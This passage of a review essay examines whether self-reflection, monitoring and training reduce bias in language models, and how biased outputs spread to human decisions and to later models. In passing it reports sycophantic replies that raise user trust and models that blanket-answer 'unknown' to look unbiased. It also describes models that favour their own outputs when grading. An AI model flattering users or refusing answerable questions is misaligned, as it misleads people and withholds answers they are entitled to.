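Suppose a model decides 100 loan applications and gets 10 wrong because of a bias. It then reviews them all, correcting 8 of the 10 biased decisions but overturning 6 of the 90 sound ones. Biased decisions fall by 80%, from 10 to 2, but accuracy rises by only 2 points, from 90% to 92%, because the review also adds 6 errors. Researchers need to report both figures, because the 80% fall alone overstates the benefit of the review, and the small gain in accuracy doesn't show that most of the bias has gone or that the errors now fall mostly on different applicants.

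The net gain also depends on how common the bias is. This review fixes 80% of the biased decisions and overturns about 6.7% of the sound ones. By the break-even formula for Theron's warnings, the review fixes more decisions than it wrongly overturns only if more than 7.7% of decisions are biased.

Biased errors can be rarer than that. *Self-Debias* (2026) examined 1,000 answers by Qwen3-8B to questions from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA. The model made 89 errors, and 29.2% of them, about 26, involved a reasoning step that relied on a stereotype. A review with the rates in the example would fix about 21 of those 26 errors but overturn about 61 of the 911 correct answers.

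BBQ can expose this kind of damage because each scenario has both an ambiguous and a clear version. The ambiguous version works like the questions in *ImplicitBBQ*, with "unknown" as the right answer. The clear version adds the missing evidence, so the right answer is one of the two people. A model that always answered "unknown" would show no bias and score 100% on the ambiguous questions, but 0% on the clear ones.

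*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reflect on a set of written principles, called a constitution. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) includes results for self-debiasing, in which a model tries to remove bias from its own answers.

| Model and method | Ambiguous questions right | Clear questions right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no constitution | 25.7% | 86.9% | 56.3% |
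| Base model, "safety" constitution | 92.4% | 48.8% | 70.6% |
| Base model, "harmful" constitution | 4.5% | 89.4% | 47.0% |
| Reflection-trained model, "harmful" constitution | 98.2% | 10.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 54.5% | 91.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1, self-debiasing | 87.7% | 73.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 59.0% | 84.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.2, self-debiasing | 66.1% | 74.2% | 70.1% |

The reflection-trained model had a bias score of almost exactly zero on the ambiguous questions, but it followed a blanket rule, answering "unknown" almost every time. A model with good monitoring would withhold an answer on the ambiguous questions and still answer the clear ones.

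Self-debiasing improved Llama-3.1's results on this benchmark, where half the questions are ambiguous. By the same break-even reasoning, it helps Llama-3.1 if more than 35% of questions are ambiguous and Llama-3.2 only if more than 59% are, but the share of ambiguous questions in ordinary use is unknown.

### Asking a model to check itself

The simplest intervention is to ask the model a follow-up question. *Could you be wrong* recommends the question in its title, which the psychologist Thomas Hills, who wrote the paper, adapted from research on human judgment. The paper gives example conversations with GPT-4o but no success rates. Hills ran each case more than ten times and describes the results as qualitatively consistent. He reports similar results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

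In one example, ChatGPT explained the "too much choice" effect, in which people with more options are less likely to choose or less happy with their choice. It left out a large meta-analysis that found an average effect of virtually zero, and mentioned the controversy only after the follow-up question. In another, ChatGPT answered a question about a disease of an invented organ, then pointed out that the disease seemed to be fictional.

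The question clearly brings out information that a user would want. But Hills doesn't show what happens when the first answer is sound. A model that replied "Yes, I could be wrong" to everything would produce similar conversations. In the example with gendered word lists, ChatGPT criticized its biased list and offered to revise it, but didn't produce a corrected one.

Scholten and colleagues base their claim that reflection reduces bias on a larger experiment, reported in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 descriptions of people in various professions that needlessly used "he" or "she". They added 1,000 unbiased texts, including 300 about real people such as Nelson Mandela, so that a model couldn't succeed just by searching for pronouns. Three models then judged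 which texts were biased.

| Model | Biased texts caught | Unbiased texts kept | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 94.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.2% | 99.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | – | – | 53.3% |

Llama was barely better than chance at detecting biased texts, and reflection mainly made it flag more unbiased ones. GPT-4o-mini did best only because half the texts were biased. If 10 texts in 100 were biased, GPT-4o-mini would catch 7.7 of them and wrongly flag 5.1 of the others. Gemini would catch only 4.4 but wrongly flag 0.5, so it would make fewer errors overall (6.1, compared with 7.4 for GPT-4o-mini).

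The 77% that Liu and colleagues describe as a reduction in biased responses concerns detection, because the models only sorted existing texts. The bias was also one that any reader could see in the text. Some of the misses suggest that the monitoring model had the bias it was meant to detect, a possibility Scholten and colleagues had warned of. GPT-4o-mini did not flag some texts because it treated "he" as the normal pronoun for a professional, and Gemini's output justified calling a flight attendant "she" on the grounds that language reflects reality.

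The same experiment included a useful control only in a separate test of safety. In that test, the models translated French sentences, some of them offensive, and then reviewed whether they should have translated them. In the control condition, they judged the French sentence without considering the translation. GPT-4o-mini caught as many offensive sentences either way, but it kept 97.8% of harmless translations with reflection, compared with 82.9% without it. Having the English text to read may explain this difference equally well. Gemini did better without reflection. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 63.1% to 86.8% across seven versions.

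General warnings against bias have equally uneven effects. Huang and colleagues found that, averaged across three models, a debiasing instruction raised accuracy by 6.6 points on questions about framing, where the wording of a choice affects the decision. The same kind of instruction lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 21.8% on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and by 13.4 points on the halo effect, in which one good quality influences judgments of other qualities. They suspect that the instruction interferes with rules of thumb that were working. Monitoring that detected which bias was present would avoid this, but a general warning doesn't add such monitoring.

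### More reasoning or better monitoring

Reviewing an answer gives a model more text to work with, which could reduce bias by itself. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) compared debiasing methods and found that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting produced the least biased replies in most cases, ahead of self-reflection prompts. An improvement after self-reflection may therefore have little to do with the instruction to look for bias.

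The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment that measured bias indirectly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on descriptions of a person with twelve attributes, including race, age, weight and religion. The models judged whether each description fitted common expectations. They were then told to review their understanding for stereotypes and shown the same description again.

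Zhang and colleagues measured bias from the models' activations rather than their answers. They used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words to find a direction in the activations that separates the two sets. Their measure, u, is how far the activation for the last word, "person", lies along this direction. If a model associated every group equally with pleasantness, u wouldn't change when "white" became "black" or "old" became "young". After reflection, the variance of u across all the descriptions fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model.

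The two reflection prompts with explicit guidance reduced the variance by 89% and 84% on average. A third prompt, without that guidance, still reduced it by 69%. Most of the effect may therefore come from something all three prompts share, such as a second reading of the description in a longer conversation. A comparison in which the model reread the description without reflecting would have shown how much of the reduction came from rereading alone.

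Zhang and colleagues also found that, in every model, bias grew in some social categories, and concluded that reflection can lock in particular prejudices. Part of this growth may come from how they calculated it. For each category, they divided the gap between two groups by the standard deviation of u, which reflection also reduces. If the variance falls by 73%, the standard deviation falls to 52% of its old value (√0.27), so a gap that shrank by 30% would appear to have grown by 35%.

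More elaborate prompts can also do harm. Metacognitive prompting, introduced in 2024, takes a model through five stages: understanding the question, making a first judgment, evaluating it, deciding, and rating its confidence. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) replaced these with planning, monitoring and evaluation, the three stages in psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. On school mathematics, the new prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 80.7% to 69.6%, while Qwen3-8B, which was trained in long reasoning, stayed at about 92%. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the required stages distracted Llama from the problem.

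They also report that successful self-correction rose from 16.3% to 50% of errors. Given the error rates in their 580 comparisons, that means a change from about 7 corrections in 43 errors to about 12 in 24. The result is encouraging but rests on few cases, and none of the tasks measured social bias.

### Training models to judge themselves

Training can change monitoring more deeply than a prompt can. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for knowing how well they had done. The training works as follows:

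1. The model writes several answers to a question and attaches a confidence rating to each sentence.
2. The trainers estimate the model's underlying confidence in each sentence from how consistently its other answers support it.
3. They compute F, the share of sentences in which the stated confidence is close to the underlying confidence.
4. The model predicts F for its own answer, and the trainers score the prediction:

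Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens answers that score above their group's average. The new method multiplies the part of the training signal for faithful confidence by 1 + Z. For a perfect prediction, Z is 1, so that part doubles. If a model predicts 90% and the true figure is 50%, Z is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is a good comparison because the two versions used the same rewards and differed only in this multiplier. The faithfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's confidence ratings, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary training and to 0.84 with the multiplier. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.54 to 0.51 with ordinary training but rose to 0.83 with the multiplier. Within each model, accuracy differed by no more than 2 points between the two kinds of training. The experiment therefore changed how well the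 models judged themselves while keeping their first-order ability nearly constant, as a test of the myopia theory requires.

The main results include no measure of bias, and there is reason to doubt that this training would reduce it. The training aims to match the model's confidence to the consistency of its answers, so it could make the model sound more certain of answers that are consistently biased. The reward also includes terms for correct answers and for confidence that matches accuracy, which discourage this when the trainers know the right answer. Even so, Llama's Brier score was worse with the multiplier (0.26) than without it (0.20).

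Another approach does not rely on consistency alone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models to report whether they know a fact and tests them on invented facts they have only just learned, so a model can't pass by judging how hard a topic usually is. Models trained this way would be worth testing for bias.

Other researchers train models directly to correct bias. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) teaches models five techniques that psychologists use with people, such as replacing a stereotype and taking another person's perspective. Each training example pairs a biased text with a corrected version. A language model checked 1,000 pairs and judged 89.8% of the original texts to be biased. From the other 100 or so, the trained model may have learned to correct text that wasn't biased.

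Correcting bias in the middle of an answer seems to be harder. *Self-Debias* forced models to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, such as the idea that chief executives need to be dominant. In 12% to 33% of cases, the models then wrote a word like "wait" or "but", which suggests that they were reconsidering, but they usually still reached the biased conclusion. *Self-Debias* trains models to complete the correction. Like Schuster and colleagues' training against repetition, this training could succeed by changing first-order habits without changing monitoring.

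### Building a check into the system

Scholten and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, the think-quiet protocol. The name reverses "think-aloud protocol", a method in which psychologists ask people to voice their thoughts while they work. Before each reply, the model or a second model coupled to it would update a hidden record containing:

- the task and the user's apparent assumption
- a tentative answer and the evidence for it
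- any risk of the five symptoms, such as repeated claims or an unreliable source

The visible reply would then depend on this record. The model might drop an unsupported claim, express more doubt or resist agreeing with the user. Scholten and colleagues report no test of the protocol. They suggest comparing scores on bias benchmarks before and after adding it. That wouldn't be enough, because a model that learned to answer "unknown" to every question could also improve its scores. They accept that control can be misapplied.

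Many models already reason in text that users don't see, so much of the protocol exists in another form. The new part is the checklist. It could work well for documents in a prompt, but for a belief from training, the model would have to supply the evidence from memory.

*Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaCrit, the nearest system with test results. One copy of a model answers the question, a second assesses the answer without changing it, a third criticises the reasoning in light of that assessment, and a fourth writes the final version. The design follows Nelson and Narens in separating monitoring, done by the second copy, from control, done by the third. Every question goes through all four copies, but the correction is supposed to be small when the monitor finds nothing wrong.

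Hou and colleagues show that indiscriminate criticism can make even a strong model less accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.3% on its own. Its score fell to 85.2% with a rival method that combines the views of several simulated experts, and rose to 98.8% with MetaCrit. Selective criticism therefore looks much safer than more criticism, although the two methods also use different prompts.

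The evidence on bias is less informative. MetaCrit reduced measured toxicity to zero on two benchmarks of offensive text about social groups, but so did several other methods, and a reply can be biased without being toxic.

### The closest experiment so far

Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a model does better with a correction only when its reasoning shows signs of bias. After each step t of the reasoning, a monitor gives a bias score b from 0 to 1, and software keeps a running total:

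Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + bₜ − k)

The constant k keeps small scores from adding up. When the total exceeds a threshold h, the software inserts a message that names the suspected problem and prompts the model to reconsider. With k = 0.3 and h = 1, for example, scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 give totals of 0, 0.6 and 1.1, so the message appears after the third step.

One version of the monitor is a language model that reads the latest step and rates how much it relies on a stereotype instead of the stated evidence. Kim and colleagues compared this version on GPT-4o-mini with a general reminder given at fixed intervals. The reminders lowered accuracy on BBQ's clear questions, and the monitored version recovered most of the loss while interrupting far less often. The frequency of interruptions did not explain this advantage, as tests with reminders at other intervals showed, including ones that matched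 the monitor's number of interruptions. The advantage also held when a different model did the monitoring.

The other version scores each question by how much more probability the model gives to the stereotypical answer than to "not enough information". It improved accuracy on ambiguous questions in all six open models tested, but lowered accuracy on clear ones in five of them, because the evidence sometimes supports the stereotypical answer. If a story about an old man and a young man states that the old man forgot his keys, the model should strongly favor "the old man", but this produces a high score just as a prejudice would.

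Both versions feed the same control loop, so the experiment comes close to varying monitoring alone. The results fit the theory's prediction that control is only as good as the signal it receives. But the timed reminders used a general message while the monitored versions used a specific one, so Kim and colleagues can't separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of better wording.

They found that interruptions sometimes used up a model's allowance of reasoning steps before it answered, which can look like a loss of accuracy. They also found that mismatched labels in BBQ prevented standard scoring code from identifying the stereotypical answer for 17% to 50% of the questions in the affected categories. Other studies' scores from uncorrected code can therefore make models look less biased than they are.

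### What a causal test needs

A convincing experiment needs a comparison pass of equal length with no metacognitive content, because extra reasoning alone might reduce bias. Lengths can differ unintentionally. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), the trained model's reasoning ran about 6% longer than the baseline's, so the researchers had to check that length didn't explain why a judge preferred it. The experiment also needs a test of whether the model corrects selectively and an indirect measure of bias, since models often show little bias when a question names a social group.

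| Experiment | Comparison pass | Indirect measure of bias | Test of selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Could you be wrong* | None | Word lists, as examples only | None |
| Liu and colleagues, reflection prompts | In the safety test only | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reflection without guidance | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | General reminders, including a matched number | No | Yes |

None of these experiments has all three, and none compares a review with an equally long pass on an unrelated matter.

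Schuster and colleagues' repeated tables would suit a stronger test, because researchers know which evidence is redundant. Half of the prompts could contain two copies of a table from one source, which should count as one piece of evidence. The other half could contain matching tables from two independent sources, which should count for more. A model that discounted every repeated table would do badly on the second half.

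The same model would then answer each prompt under four conditions: without a second pass, after an equally long check of something irrelevant such as the layout, after a check of where the evidence came from, and after warnings from outside software. Researchers could vary how accurately the software places its warnings, but would have to keep the total number the same. In the earlier example of a 20-point skew, warning the model on 90% of skewed prompts instead of 50% should lower the average remaining bias from 14 points to 9.2. If badly placed warnings reduced bias just as much, they would be working as a general call for caution.

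Biases from training need a separate experiment, because researchers can't identify the skewed examples by inspecting a finished model. They could plant a known skew in a small model's training text, make two copies of the model, and train one to judge its own reliability on unrelated subjects before comparing both on indirect tests of the planted bias. If the copy with better self-assessment detected the bias but remained just as biased, the failure would be in control. If it never detected the bias, the training would have improved a kind of monitoring that doesn't cover that bias.

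## How uncorrected bias reaches people and later models

A bias can recur in a model's outputs, change the judgments of the people who use those outputs, and return in the text and ratings that train later models. The evidence for recurrence is strong, because experiments on hiring and loans found repeatable differences in how models judged otherwise identical applications. A 3-percentage-point preference applied to 100,000 applications shifts a net 3,000 outcomes in one direction. Controlled experiments also show that biased advice changes people's decisions, at least for the length of a session. The evidence that bias grows from one model to the next is much weaker and comes mainly from small models trained under artificial conditions.

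### Hiring with a biased adviser

Human review is supposed to catch a biased hiring tool's errors. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct for a tool's racial bias.

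In the experiment, 528 people recruited online screened applicants for 16 jobs, such as construction manager and housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The four qualified candidates had about equally good CVs, so participants had no good reason to favour either group.

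Participants first chose candidates without advice. They then completed three scenarios in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. Wilson and colleagues simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked CVs. Some participants saw the moderate bias reversed. The table covers 1,526 scenarios. The "AI" columns give the share of recommendations that favoured white candidates. The "people" columns give the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates than others.

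| Advice | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

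When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Their choices did differ when the bias was severe, but they still followed the AI's advice most of the time. Wilson concludes that people accept an AI's bias unless it is obvious.

It is less clear that people noticed the severe bias and resisted it. Suppose they follow a fixed share f of all advice and otherwise favour each group equally often:

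people's rate = 50% + f × (AI's rate − 50%)

With f = 0.81, this gives about 90% for severe bias in high-paid jobs and 69% for moderate bias. The observed 75% is a little higher than 69%, but the experiment was too small to conclude much from that difference. Even the 12-point difference between no advice and neutral advice in low-paid jobs was not significant.

The task also made it easy to go along with the AI. Nobody can spot a moderate bias from a single scenario, and following advice about equally good candidates doesn't lower the quality of the hire. Professional recruiters might resist more if the tool recommended weaker candidates. But even among people who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates lowered the chance of a mostly white selection for high-paid jobs by 44.6 points. The unreported hiring preferences that Arcuschin and colleagues found were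 only a few points, so a reviewer would be even less likely to notice them.

### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. The experiments tested whether people who follow biased advice remain biased when they later judge for themselves.

In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53.1% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments, and it classified 65.3% of new sets as sad. Another 50 people then did the task with the network. Their "sad" answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to 56.3% during the interaction, reaching 61.4% in the last block. They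 gave these answers before seeing the network's response to the same faces, so they weren't just copying it.

The network enlarged the bias because the human labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point skew towards "sad", its answers had a 3-point skew too. When they used random labels with the same skew, it answered "sad" every time. If the faces don't help to predict the label and 53% of labels are "sad", always answering "sad" gives the fewest errors. A language model that always picks the most likely word enlarges a skew in the same way.

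Glickman and Sharot also replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's judgments, and found no significant increase in bias. But when participants believed that these human answers came from an AI, their rate of "sad" answers rose to 54.6% by the last block. So both the network's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI seem to matter.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate program made their estimates more accurate. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two programs had equally large effects, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. This is a failure of monitoring in the users, who did not recognise how much the biased program had shaped their judgments.

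A third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

None of these systems was a language model, and nobody knows how long the effects last. The face experiment shows bias passing from people to a machine and then to other people. Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, but they did not train a new network on the second group's judgments, so the idea that the bias would keep growing with further rounds is an extrapolation.

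### The missing warning

Someone who can't check an answer has to judge it partly by how confident it sounds. If the model sounds equally sure of everything, that cue is useless. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about reliability gets lost between model and user.

Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o-mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task, so they contained information about correctness that the explanations did not convey.

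Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers were no more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When participants overrode its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that the model is unsure is more useful to someone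 who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

Other experiments also found that the certainty a model displays affects people's confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about 0.25 points more confident in their decisions on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Whether its advice was correct made a difference of only about 0.14 points. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing how uncertain a model was about its whole answer lowered users' confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens had no significant effect. These changes in confidence may not carry over fully to behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* cites research that found people rely on a model most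 when it sounds confident and they are unsure.

Post-training may be one reason models rarely express doubt. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* points out that human raters tend to prefer answers that express no doubt, and that developers train models on those preferences. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest another reason, that models become committed to the answer they have already written. Theron considered this as a cause of missing warnings in mathematics.

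Better wording can only pass on a signal that the model already has. Yax and colleagues found that small models' confidence on unfamiliar topics followed the consistency of their answers. If such a model had a stable bias, matching its wording to its internal confidence would put "I am sure" in front of the biased answers, and users would probably trust them more. Nobody has tested this directly. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether confidence ratings would have changed what reviewers did.

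### Questions that shape their own answers

Users can also introduce a bias through the question they ask. In Scholten and colleagues' example of two political parties, the governing party gets twice as much coverage as the other, but half of the opinions about each party are favourable. A voter who asks for advantages sees the governing party receive two-thirds of the praise, so it looks better, while a voter who asks for disadvantages sees it receive two-thirds of the criticism, so it looks worse. To compare the parties, both voters needed the share of opinions about each that are favourable.

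Each voter may then take the answer as the model's own view, without realising how much the question shaped it. The answer also becomes part of the prompt for the next one. If the voter who asked for advantages then asks which party would govern better, the prompt already contains a long list of the government's advantages and a shorter list for the opposition. Scholten and colleagues expect user and model to reinforce each other in this way. A model that monitored how the question had affected its choice of evidence could add the missing disadvantages or point out the uneven coverage.

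The example is a calculation that assumes the answer mirrors the amount of coverage. There is better evidence that people like having their views confirmed. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which flattering or overly agreeable replies increased users' trust in a model and their preference for it. If developers train on such preferences, the next model may agree with its users even more.

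### Bias that returns through training

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that these effects form a loop in which biased outputs change human decisions, the results enter the text and feedback used for training, and each new model is more biased than the last. They cite Wilson and colleagues' experiment as evidence for the effect on people, but they cite no experiment that follows the bias into a later model.

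Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a shorter loop in which a model learns directly from its own text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies. The model then went through five rounds of writing new biographies and training on them. In one version, each new biography began with 30 tokens from a real one. In the other, the model wrote the whole text after seeing three real examples.

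Proskurina and colleagues measured how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women, with zero meaning no difference. The table compares this gender gap with the model's score on a general knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%.

| Round | Gender gap, real openings | Knowledge, real openings | Gender gap, real examples | Knowledge, real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
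| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The first round supports their main claim that bias can grow before a model's general ability visibly declines. The later rounds are less consistent. With real openings, the largest increase in bias came after the knowledge score had dropped. With real examples, the gap rose and then fell almost to where it started, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. A second measure of social bias ended higher in both versions, but the model's preference for stereotypical sentences showed no clear trend.

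The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which political bias grew over repeated training even when the researchers prevented the general decline. It also reports that models trained on their own ratings increasingly favour their own outputs. This is a form of the shared-bias problem that Scholten and colleagues raised, since the model that grades the answers shares the preferences of the model that wrote them. The title of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggests, in contrast, that repeating finetuning mostly has no further effect.

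Whether bias builds up should depend on how much human text remains and how much each model exaggerates. Let h be the skew in human writing, measured in points away from an even split. Suppose that each model multiplies the skew in its training text by a, and that a share λ of the next model's training text comes from the previous model. The skew in the training text is then

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)h + λ × a × dₜ

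and, if λ × a is below 1, it settles at

d = (1 − λ)h / (1 − λa)

With h = 10 and a = 1.2, the skew settles at 10.9 points if 30% of the text comes from the previous model. At 80%, it reaches 50 points, so all the text leans the same way. If models copy the skew without exaggerating it (a = 1), it stays at 10 points. *LLM Biases* (2026) derives a related result for recommendation systems, whose long-run variety depends on how much of their data reflects users' own choices rather than those of AI agents.

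Developers can influence both quantities. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recommends checking where training text comes from and filtering it. This can lower λ, but it requires a reliable way to detect model-written text. Removing duplicates also helps, although it can miss paraphrases. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) recommends using well-calibrated models that sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely one, which should keep a closer to 1. It also recommends keeping people involved in producing data.

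Filters can introduce biases. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how developers used an automated toxicity scorer to remove text before training, and researchers used the same scorer to grade the finished models. If the scorer wrongly flagged harmless text, that text was left out of the training data, and the evaluation couldn't reveal the mistake.

No filter for machine-written text would catch a biased hiring decision or opinion that a person adopted from a model, because a person wrote it. In the formula, this would raise h itself. Marin-Llobet and colleagues' argument depends most on this part of the loop, which remains conjecture. Testing it would mean training one model on judgments people made with a biased system and another on judgments they made alone, then comparing the two models' biases.
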